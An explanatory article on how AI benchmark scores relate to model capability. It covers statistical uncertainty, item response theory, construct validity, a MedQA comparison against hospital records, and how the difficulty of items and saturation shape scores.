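# What benchmark scores show about the capability of AI models

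## What does a benchmark score report?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. A model's score is its average mark over all the items, usually the percentage correct. People commonly read the score as a measure of capability, meaning what the model can do across a range of tasks, including tasks nobody has tested it on.

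The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use AI benchmark scores to market new models, and how the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

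### How evaluators produce a score

MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 exam-style questions with up to ten options each, follows the usual procedure. For each question, an evaluator gives the model a prompt containing the question, instructions and perhaps a few solved examples. The model writes an answer. A program picks out the chosen letter, compares it with the answer key and records a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't. The score is the average of these marks.

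Other benchmarks use the same procedure but a different marking rule. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problem reports from software projects. The model edits the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the edit works. Terminal-Bench, which contains system administration tasks, gives partial marks. When answers are too open-ended for a simple answer key, the grader is often another language model, according to NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement.

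Whatever the marking rule, the result is a table with a row for each model, a column for each item and a mark in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, treats this table as the basic object of the field. It warns that a row often represents more than a model. In tests where the model acts over many steps, it works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure, so the mark reflects the model and scaffold together. The chapter also warns that one set of items can yield several tables. The textbook's collection holds six versions of CRUXEval, a test of reading code, which differ in whether they allow partial marks and in which part of the test they count.

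### The score, the expected score and the capability

Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. The observed score, 86%, is a fact about one run on one list of questions.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run might give 424 or 437. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Most readers therefore want the expected score, which is the average over a very large number of runs. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes two kinds of expected score. Benchmark accuracy is the expected score on the exact items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is the expected score on the wider population of similar items from which the benchmark's items are a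 sample. Generalized accuracy is less certain, because another sample of items would have given a different result. NIST's analysis of 22 models shows that two models may differ reliably in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

Whether accuracy on the particular questions or generalized accuracy matters more depends on how the score will be used. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the only aim is to know the list. For most benchmarks, nobody cares about the particular questions, so generalized accuracy is the better target.

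Someone who concludes from a score of 430 out of 500 that a model "reasons well" is claiming that the result carries over to other wordings, other kinds of task and real use. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that a larger set of items makes the estimate of the expected score more precise but does not strengthen this claim. Whether the evidence supports the claim is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports statements about the trait it is supposed to measure.

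### Equal scores from different models

An average score also doesn't show which items a model solved. On a benchmark of 50 easy items and 50 hard ones, a model that solves all the easy items and none of the hard ones scores 50%, and so does a model that solves half of each.

The two models no longer tie when the mix of easy and hard items changes. If they keep the same success rates on a test with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, A scores 80% and B still scores 50%. With 20 easy items and 80 hard ones, A scores 20% and B again scores 50%. The original tie therefore depended on the 50–50 split as well as on the models. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a score more generally as a model's success rate at each level of difficulty, averaged with weights that depend on how many items the benchmark has at that level. Two models that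 match on easy items but differ widely on hard ones will therefore get nearly the same score on a benchmark made up mostly of easy items.

To talk about difficulty in this way, we need a scale that holds both models and items. The simplest one gives each model a single number for its ability, written θ, and each item a single number for its difficulty, written b. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

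P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

This response curve, also known as the Rasch model, is S-shaped when plotted against ability. It stays near zero for models far below the item's difficulty, passes through one half where ability equals difficulty, and flattens near one.

The unit of the scale is the logit. If p is the chance of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Rearranging the curve's equation gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b, so the model's ability θ minus the item's difficulty b equals the log-odds of success. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

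| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 12% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |

Equal steps in logits do not add equal percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 points, and going from 1 to 2 adds only 15. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for degrees Celsius, so "twice the ability" has no meaning here, but differences in ability do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* shows that when two models attempt the same item, the ratio of their odds of success is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), which does not depend on the item's difficulty. If the curve holds, the comparison between two models is therefore the same on any items.

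That "if" covers several assumptions. One is that guessing plays no part, although a model that picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time. Two others are that every item's curve is equally steep and that each model has a single ability. When all of these hold, knowing which items a model solved adds nothing about its ability beyond the total number of correct answers. Reporting a plain average assumes this.

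Models A and B show how it can fail. If the easy items are four logits below a model's ability and the hard ones four logits above, the curve predicts that the model will solve about 49 easy items and 1 hard one. Model A's results fit that prediction well, but Model B's do not fit at all. Changing B's ability estimate cannot fix this, because a model that fails half of the easy items should fail practically all of the hard ones. More likely, the items that are easy or hard for B differ from those that are easy or hard for other models. Perhaps B is strong at mathematics and weak at coding, and each half of the test contains some of both. One number cannot describe such a model, and the problem is not visible in its 50% score.

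θ and b can't be observed directly, so statisticians estimate them together from the results of many models on many items, using a family of methods called item response theory.

### How much of a score is chance

Even when the curve fits perfectly, luck moves the score. A mark that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the expected one:

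standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/198), or about 3.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.4 points, each way, so the result is compatible with an expected score from roughly 64% to 76%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

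*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains this interval, which treats the items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items and is therefore an interval for generalized accuracy. Its width reflects chance in both which items were sampled and which answers the model happened to give. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the variation in the answers. In Miller's illustration, where the model's chances of answering each item correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer per item cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

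The formula understates uncertainty on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy and found that at 100 items the standard 95% interval contained that accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at extreme scores. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the model's accuracy were certain to be 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that gives roughly 84% to 100% in this case. In draft guidance reported by ExecutiveGov, NIST recommends that evaluators publish standard errors or confidence intervals with their results, which many still don't do.

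#### Related items

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but they often aren't. Reading tests include many questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how reusing templates affects the variation in scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. Across samples of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with ten variants each. The ordinary confidence interval was almost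 the same width in both cases, and in the second it contained the true score only about half the time.

The textbook correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for these templates. With ten variants per template, the factor is about 7.7, so the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. Tasks from the same software project are much less correlated. On SWE-bench Verified, taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

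#### Comparing two models

Most people look at a score to compare it with another, and the comparison is more precise when both models answer the same items, because their results are correlated. Suppose model A solves 139 of 198 items and model B solves 149, a gap of 5 points. If each model had answered a different set of 198 items, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.5 points, and the gap would have to exceed 8.8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

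But both models answered the same items. Suppose they both got 135 right and 45 wrong. Those 180 items don't help show which model is better. On the remaining 18, only B was right 14 times and only A was right 4 times. The standard error of the gap, calculated from the item-by-item differences, is now 2.1 points, and a 5-point gap is more than twice that. The variance of the gap is Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the last term grows as the models' results on individual items match more closely. If their results had differed on 60 items, with B right on 35 and A right on 25, the standard error would have been 3.9 points and the same gap would have been unremarkable.

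Wang found that, in practice, models with similar overall accuracy tend to solve the same items, perhaps because developers train them on similar data by similar methods. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a typical pair of models near 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points when the evaluator also averages many answers per problem. However, pairing requires the item-level marks of both models. It also produces an error for each pair of models, which a leaderboard with one error bar per model cannot show.

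### What more items cannot fix

All of these methods deal with chance. Adding items doesn't reduce bias, which is error that pushes the marks in the same direction. If a lenient grader adds 5 points to a model whose true expected score is 65%, the expected result becomes 70%. With 198 items, the interval around the measured score includes 65% about two times in three. With 10,000 items, the interval extends less than a point either side and almost never includes 65%, so the larger test makes the wrong score look more certain.

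Evaluators who use a language model as the judge usually pick one judge and one wording of its instructions, and any slant in that choice affects the whole dataset. Standard 95% intervals ignore this slant. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found that these intervals contained the true value less and less often as the amount of data grew.

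Apart from chance, difficulty, format and contamination make it hard to infer ability from a score. The same model will score higher on easier items. Its score can also change with the format, which includes the wording of the prompt, the form of the answer, the marking rule and the scaffold. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or close equivalents in the training data, can give a high score to a model that has memorized the answers but could not solve new items of the same kind.

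## What would justify reading a score as a capability?

A model may succeed on a test without having the capability it tests, or fail despite having it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) uses philosophers' work on human abilities to explain how.

### What a capability is

According to Harding and Sharadin, most researchers implicitly define a model as able to do a task if it reliably succeeds in at least one setup. The setup includes everything around the model that might affect its answers, such as the prompt, the scaffold and the method of choosing words from the model's probabilities. This definition rightly allows for a capable model that fails because of a bad prompt, but it also counts accidental successes as capability. If a user instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will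 give the right answer without doing the addition.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about trying. They say a model can do a task if there is a setup in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. They count a model as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, and they don't assume that models have intentions.

An evaluator can test whether a model is adding by changing the input in two ways. The answer to "23 + 34" should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the problem is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to always output 57 fails the first check. A model that answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, and keeps both answers when the wording changes, passes both checks, so it is adding, but badly. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail the checks, calculates the success rate on the rest,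 and repeats the process in several setups. Reliable success in one setup is enough to credit the model with the capability.

This works well for addition, where everyone agrees which changes matter. In translation, almost any change of wording matters. It is also unclear how much an evaluator must reword a memorized question before the model can no longer answer it from memory. If the evaluator has to discard most of the outputs, the success rate is based on very few questions. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavior sometimes can't show whether a model has a capability, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

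### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, improves results on many tasks without changing the model. A failure is therefore good evidence against a capability only if the evaluator has tried the setups most likely to bring it out, and no evaluator can try every setup.

A model can also succeed on a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin describe research showing that GPT-4 had largely memorized a dataset of cause-and-effect pairs used to test causal reasoning. They also discuss BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. When researchers wrote items for which the shortcuts gave the wrong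 answer, BERT did much worse.

Suppose a model with a capability passes a test for it 90% of the time, and a model without the capability passes 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a model has the capability by 9 (0.9/0.1), and a failure divides them by 9.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the test leaked into the training data, and that a leak raises the pass rate of a model without the capability from 10% to 90%. Such a model then passes half the time overall, so a pass multiplies the odds that a model has the capability by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. A failure still divides them by 5. If there is instead a 50% chance that the prompt is poor enough to lower a capable model's pass rate from 90% to 10%, a pass multiplies the odds by 5 and a failure divides them by only 1.8.

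| Situation | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| No leak, good prompt | 9 | 9 |
| 50% chance of a leak | 1.8 | 5 |
| 50% chance of a poor prompt | 5 | 1.8 |

Contamination mainly weakens successes as evidence that a model has a capability, while poor prompting mainly weakens failures as evidence that it lacks one. Both are biases, so repeating the same test doesn't reduce them.

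All of this assumes that the evaluator knows what counts as doing the task. That is easy for addition but hard for "mathematical reasoning", where the evaluator has to decide which problems to set and how to mark them. Whether those choices capture mathematical reasoning is a question of construct validity.

### Three accounts of construct validity

A score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, might be read as a measure of mathematical reasoning. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what would make this kind of reading valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares their three most influential answers.

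#### A network of expected relations

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a trait gets its meaning from its relations to other traits and to test results. They called this set of relations a nomological network. To apply the idea to GSM8K, researchers would first write down what they expect of mathematical reasoning. They might expect it to show up in tasks such as continuing number sequences, to correlate with working memory (holding information in mind while using it), and to have little to do with emotional intelligence.

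Researchers would then test many models on GSM8K, other mathematics tests, working memory tests and emotional intelligence tests. If GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning, its scores should rise and fall with those on the other mathematics tests and the working memory tests, but not with those on the emotional intelligence tests. Psychologists call the first kind of check convergent and the second discriminant.

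#### An argument from score to use

Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, asked whether the evidence supports what people conclude from a score and how they use it. Suppose a school wants to use GSM8K scores to choose a mathematics tutor. It would have to argue that the answers were marked correctly, that the results carry over to other word problems, that a model that solves problems well can also explain them to children, and that choosing a tutor this way does no harm. If the evidence doesn't support one of these claims, this use of the score is invalid, though using the same score to choose a program that checks homework answers might still be valid.

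*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this way of thinking to AI. It distinguishes claims about a criterion, which people can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they can't. If a model solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and people can check this by giving it those questions. It is much weaker evidence that the model has reached the level of human experts in mathematical reasoning, which also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured.

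A benchmark that measures reasoning poorly can still support a narrower claim. Salaudeen and colleagues trace this idea to Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

#### A trait that causes the score

The hardest condition to meet comes from Denny Borsboom, who argued in 2004 that a test measures a trait only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For GSM8K to measure mathematical reasoning, that trait would have to exist inside the models, and the better models would have to score higher because they have more of it.

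Contamination shows why Borsboom isn't satisfied with correlations. If some developers train their models on many more leaked mathematics tests than others do, those models will do well on GSM8K and every other leaked test. The scores will then correlate as the network predicts, even though the cause is exposure to the tests.

### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben argues for Cronbach and Meehl's network. The main objection to Borsboom's account is that nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal property. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning in general. Freiesleben thinks Messick and Kane's account offers too little help in defining reasoning, and that including a test's ethical and practical consequences makes it hard to say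 where validity is established.

The network, by contrast, defines what researchers mean by reasoning and yields predictions they can check. Psychologists have struggled to build rich networks because they can't easily give the same people dozens of tests, but extra tests are easy to run on language models. Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top.

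A defender of Borsboom can reply that if nobody can find reasoning inside the models, researchers should stop claiming to measure it. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. Freiesleben also points out that if a real trait caused the scores, it would produce systematic correlations, so the network is at least a necessary test. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't resolve the contamination example, because scores can pass a necessary test for the wrong reason.

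Defenders of Messick and Kane can argue that scores are useful for prediction. Salaudeen and colleagues note that if olympiad scores reliably predict accuracy on college linear algebra, they may be valid for that purpose even if nobody agrees on what "mathematical reasoning" means. A company choosing a model for linear algebra doesn't need a theory of reasoning. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical traits usually need a theoretical network to support them, and Freiesleben allows that the accounts may be complementary.

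The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people, and a language model's abilities may be organized differently. Freiesleben argues that readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense anyway, so researchers should start from the human theory and revise it if necessary. But when scores don't fit the network, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. Researchers who followed that rule strictly could throw out sound benchmarks because models don't resemble people.

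Mismatched results on reasoning tests can be hard to interpret. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models that had done well on established reasoning benchmarks struggled with tasks in invented languages. The paper considers whether the new tasks simply test something other than reasoning. It rejects this explanation on the grounds that much of what people call reasoning requires abstraction that is sensitive to meaning, and concludes that at least some of the established benchmarks probably lack construct validity. That may be right, but poor results on unfamiliar tasks could also come from the setup.

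Agreement between tests can be misleading too, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the capabilities researchers extract from score correlations are often stand-ins for model size. A positive correlation between GSM8K and a working memory test is therefore weak support for the network. It would be more informative if, among models of similar size, GSM8K still correlated with the working memory test but no longer with a test of emotional intelligence.

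Freiesleben argues persuasively that anyone who says a score shows "reasoning" should say what other results they expect to see. But these predictions are worth testing only if the model's size or its exposure to the test would not also produce the same results.

### What benchmark designers do

Few benchmark designers go this far. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how papers that introduce language model benchmarks deal with construct validity. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

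About 78% of the 445 papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. About 41% of the papers therefore used a widely accepted definition. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) say that researchers tend to go straight from a loose idea like "reasoning" to a test without first defining it precisely.

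Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 42.6% of cases, at least some items came from existing benchmarks, and in 38.2%, at least some came from human exams and other existing sources. (In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues give 38.2% for earlier benchmarks and human exams combined, which doesn't fit the 42.6% figure.) Reused items are more likely to be in the training data and may not suit the new benchmark's purpose. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

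Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. About 35% compared their benchmark with other benchmarks that measure similar things, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

These percentages involve a good deal of judgment. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out everything since 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

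Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K in detail and judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about treating scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". GSM8K's creators say that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also require arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from any of the three. Bean and colleagues suggest labeling how much of each skill every problem demands. They also suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression that a program evaluates, so that arithmetic mistakes don't count.

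### A medical benchmark against hospital records

Medicine is a good field for testing validity because hospitals record what doctors decided about real patients. People often take a high score on MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark based on questions from the US medical licensing exam, as evidence that a model has medical knowledge. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) used records from one large academic medical center to check MedQA's validity.

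For each MedQA question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, the researchers found ten doctors' notes whose assessment and plan included the same drug or diagnosis. They compared seven models' accuracy on the exam questions with their accuracy on the matching patients. They also calculated each model's accuracy on only those patients whose matching exam question it had answered correctly.

| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Patient cases where it got the MedQA question right |
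|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Every model did worse on the patients than on the exam, and the two rankings barely match. Llama 3 came sixth on the exam and first on the patients, while GPT-4 came second on the exam and sixth on the patients. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation as modest, but the figures in the table give −0.06, which is practically zero. But with only seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction.

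Alaa and colleagues also point out that models were only slightly more accurate on patients whose matching exam question they had answered correctly than they were overall. This comparison understates how informative the exam questions are, because the overall figure includes those same patients. A better comparison is with the patients whose questions the model got wrong. If the overall figures cover all the matched patients, Biomerge's accuracy works out to about 19% on those patients, against 49% on the others. For PMY MedLlama the figures are about 9% and 45%, while for GPT-4 they are nearly the same, at 26% and 29%. For some models, MedQA was therefore a useful indication of which conditions they could handle, even though it didn't show which model would do best in the hospital.

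The low scores on patient notes don't prove that the models lack medical knowledge either. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which may be a problem with the setup. The notes contain many more medical concepts than the exam questions, often irrelevant ones, and have no answer choices. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that matching patients by a drug or diagnosis may also be too crude. They present the experiment as a demonstration of the method, and all seven models are now old. Still, the experiment shows that a high exam score can't replace a check on real cases.

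### What counts for and against a capability claim

Broader claims about a model need more evidence. A fair test on new problems is nearly enough to show that a model solves school word problems. Claiming that it can reason mathematically requires several kinds of evidence, because each kind on its own leaves some rival explanation open.

| Kind of evidence | Counts for the claim | Counts against it |
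|---|---|---|
| Altered items | Answers change when the problem changes, and stay the same when only the wording does | Answers follow a surface cue or ignore a change in the problem |
| New items | Success continues on items written after the model's training | Success drops on new items that are no harder |
| Different setups | The model succeeds reliably in at least one setup that doesn't give the answer away | The model keeps failing in many setups chosen to suit it |
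| Other tests | Among models of similar size, scores agree with tests of the same capability more than with tests of others | Scores agree just as well with tests of unrelated capabilities |
| Results outside the tests | Scores predict success at unseen tasks or real work that the claim covers | Models with higher scores do no better there |
| The model's inner workings | Disabling a mechanism that carries out the reasoning lowers the score | The correct answers come from memorized text |

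Some of these checks depend on others. For example, a lower score on new items suggests that the model memorized the old ones only if the new items are no harder, and the model's percentage correct on each set can't show whether the new items are harder.

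## How does the difficulty of the items shape the score?

Benchmark designers choose how many easy and hard items to include, and that choice can decide which model comes first. If model A solves 95% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, while model B solves 90% and 40%, then A scores higher overall only when more than 80% of the items are easy.

| Share of hard items | Model A's score | Model B's score |
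|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.5% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 65% |

Suppose model A scores 5 points higher than model B on easy items and 20 points lower on hard ones. On a benchmark with nine easy items for each hard one, A leads by 2.5 points. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, B leads by 7.5 points, although neither model has changed.

If both models fitted the simple response curve, changing the mix of easy and hard items could change the size of the lead but not which model is ahead. Here A is about 0.7 logits ahead on the easy items and 1.0 behind on the hard ones, so a single ability value for each model can't describe the results.

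### A score as an average over difficulty

Sun and colleagues write their weighted average of success rates as an integral:

S = ∫ s(z) dν(z)

Here z is difficulty, on a scale from 0 for the easiest items to 1 for the hardest, and s(z) is the model's success rate at that difficulty. The benchmark's distribution of item difficulty is ν, which gives each of the n items a weight of 1/n, so the integral is the ordinary average of s over the items. The formula separates the model's contribution to the score, s, from the benchmark's, ν.

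A benchmark's spread may differ from the one its users care about. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how far this can distort the gap between two models:

|gap on the benchmark − gap under the intended spread| ≤ L × W

W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to produce the intended spread. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. If the gap under the intended spread is larger than L × W, the benchmark must rank the two models correctly.

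If the easy items in the example above are at 0, the hard ones are at 1, and the gap changes steadily in between, then L is 25, because B trails by 5 points on the easy items and leads by 20 on the hard ones. Turning the mostly easy benchmark into an equal mix means moving 40% of the items from 0 to 1, so W is 0.4. The distortion can therefore be at most 25 × 0.4 = 10 points. Here it is exactly 10, because B goes from 2.5 points behind to 7.5 ahead.

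The limit L is more useful for explaining the distortion than for correcting it. Finding L requires knowing how both models perform at every difficulty, and anyone who knows that can calculate the models' scores under the intended spread directly.

Sun and colleagues suggest spreading items evenly across the difficulty scale when nobody has specified an intended spread. They prove that if one model leads another by an average of 5 points over the whole scale, only an even spread guarantees a 5-point gap in the score wherever on the scale that lead lies. Any other spread could give little weight to the difficulties where the model is better.

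They compared 25 benchmarks with an even spread, using difficulties that they estimated from models' results. In ten of the benchmarks, the items would have to move an average of at least a tenth of the scale. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Items | Average distance from an even spread | Largest gap between neighboring items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
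| MedQA | 1,273 | 0.157 | 0.042 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 |

Even a benchmark with thousands of items can have them bunched at similar difficulties. These figures don't show whether a benchmark is hard, because the scale runs from each benchmark's own easiest item to its own hardest. A test of only trivial items could still have them spread evenly across its scale.

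Sun and colleagues also tested whether spreading items more evenly across difficulty levels changes how a benchmark ranks models. For each of eight mathematics benchmarks, they removed items from the difficulty levels where its items were concentrated, then compared the benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks combined. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while removing the same number of items at random gave about 0.90.

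More than half of that improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math. The reported correlations imply that its full version ordered 18 of the 66 pairs of models differently from the other benchmarks, while its evened-out version ordered 11 differently. The correlation didn't change on three of the eight benchmarks. The mix of difficulty therefore seems to matter a lot for a few benchmarks and little for most, at least within mathematics and among models of very different strengths.

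### Gains that fall between items

A benchmark can also miss progress if it has no items at the difficulty where a model has improved. In eight of the 25 benchmarks, the largest gap between item difficulties covered at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the five largest gaps together covered half the scale.

Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighboring items, no statistical test on the benchmark's results is guaranteed to detect the improvement better than chance. The whole band might lie between two items, and then repeated runs would not help. If the band is wider than the largest gap, at least one item must fall inside it, and enough repeated runs will reveal the improvement.

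This is a worst case. Under the simple response curve, a model becomes more likely to answer each item correctly as its ability rises, so its expected score rises even when its ability falls in a gap between item difficulties.

Sun and colleagues showed that a test can miss an improvement if it lacks problems of the right difficulty. They gave three models a little extra training, each aimed at a gap in difficulty in one of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME tests. Each model attempted every problem 32 times before and after the training. None of the original tests detected an improvement, but all three did after the researchers added one problem at the missing difficulty to each.

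But the added problem accounts for most of the improvement. The reported gains imply that the model in the 2026 case went from failing all 32 attempts at the new problem to solving all 32. On the other 30 problems, it gained two correct answers in 960 attempts. The model seems to have learned to solve one kind of problem more than it improved across a range of difficulty.

### Why percentage points are unequal steps

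Steady progress can look like a slowdown because equal steps in logits don't add equal percentage points. If a developer's models improved by one logit a year on a benchmark whose items were all equally difficult, their scores might go from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The 7-point gain from 88% to 95% takes as much progress as the 23-point gain from 50% to 73%.

Spreading the difficulties out makes the steps more equal. The last column of this table assumes an even spread from three logits below zero to three above:

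| Ability (logits) | Score if every item has difficulty 0 | Score if difficulties run evenly from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 78% |
| 3 | 95% | 88% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% |

The same 10-point gain can therefore mean different amounts of progress on two benchmarks, or in two parts of the same one.

High scores also look more precise than they are. On 200 equally difficult items, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points at a score of 50% and 1 point at 98%. But when the model's ability is measured in logits, the standard error is 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of items and p is the proportion correct, so it rises from 0.14 at 50% to 0.51 at 98%.

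#### Floors

Guessing compresses the other end of the scale. If g is the chance of guessing correctly, the response curve becomes:

P(correct) = g + (1 − g)σ(θ − b)

With four options, the guessing rate g is 25%. A model four logits below an item's difficulty has a 26% chance of getting it right, and a model three logits below has a 29% chance. One logit of progress therefore adds only about 2 points, which few benchmarks are large enough to detect. Items that require a written answer have a guessing rate close to zero, but they have the same problem if they are so hard that every model fails nearly all of them.

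### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common this is among 60 text benchmarks. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models' scores are also indistinguishable but well below the maximum. A stagnant benchmark may become useful again when developers find a better way to build models.

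Their index of saturation compares the best score with the fifth best:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the standard error. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, which the study counts as high.

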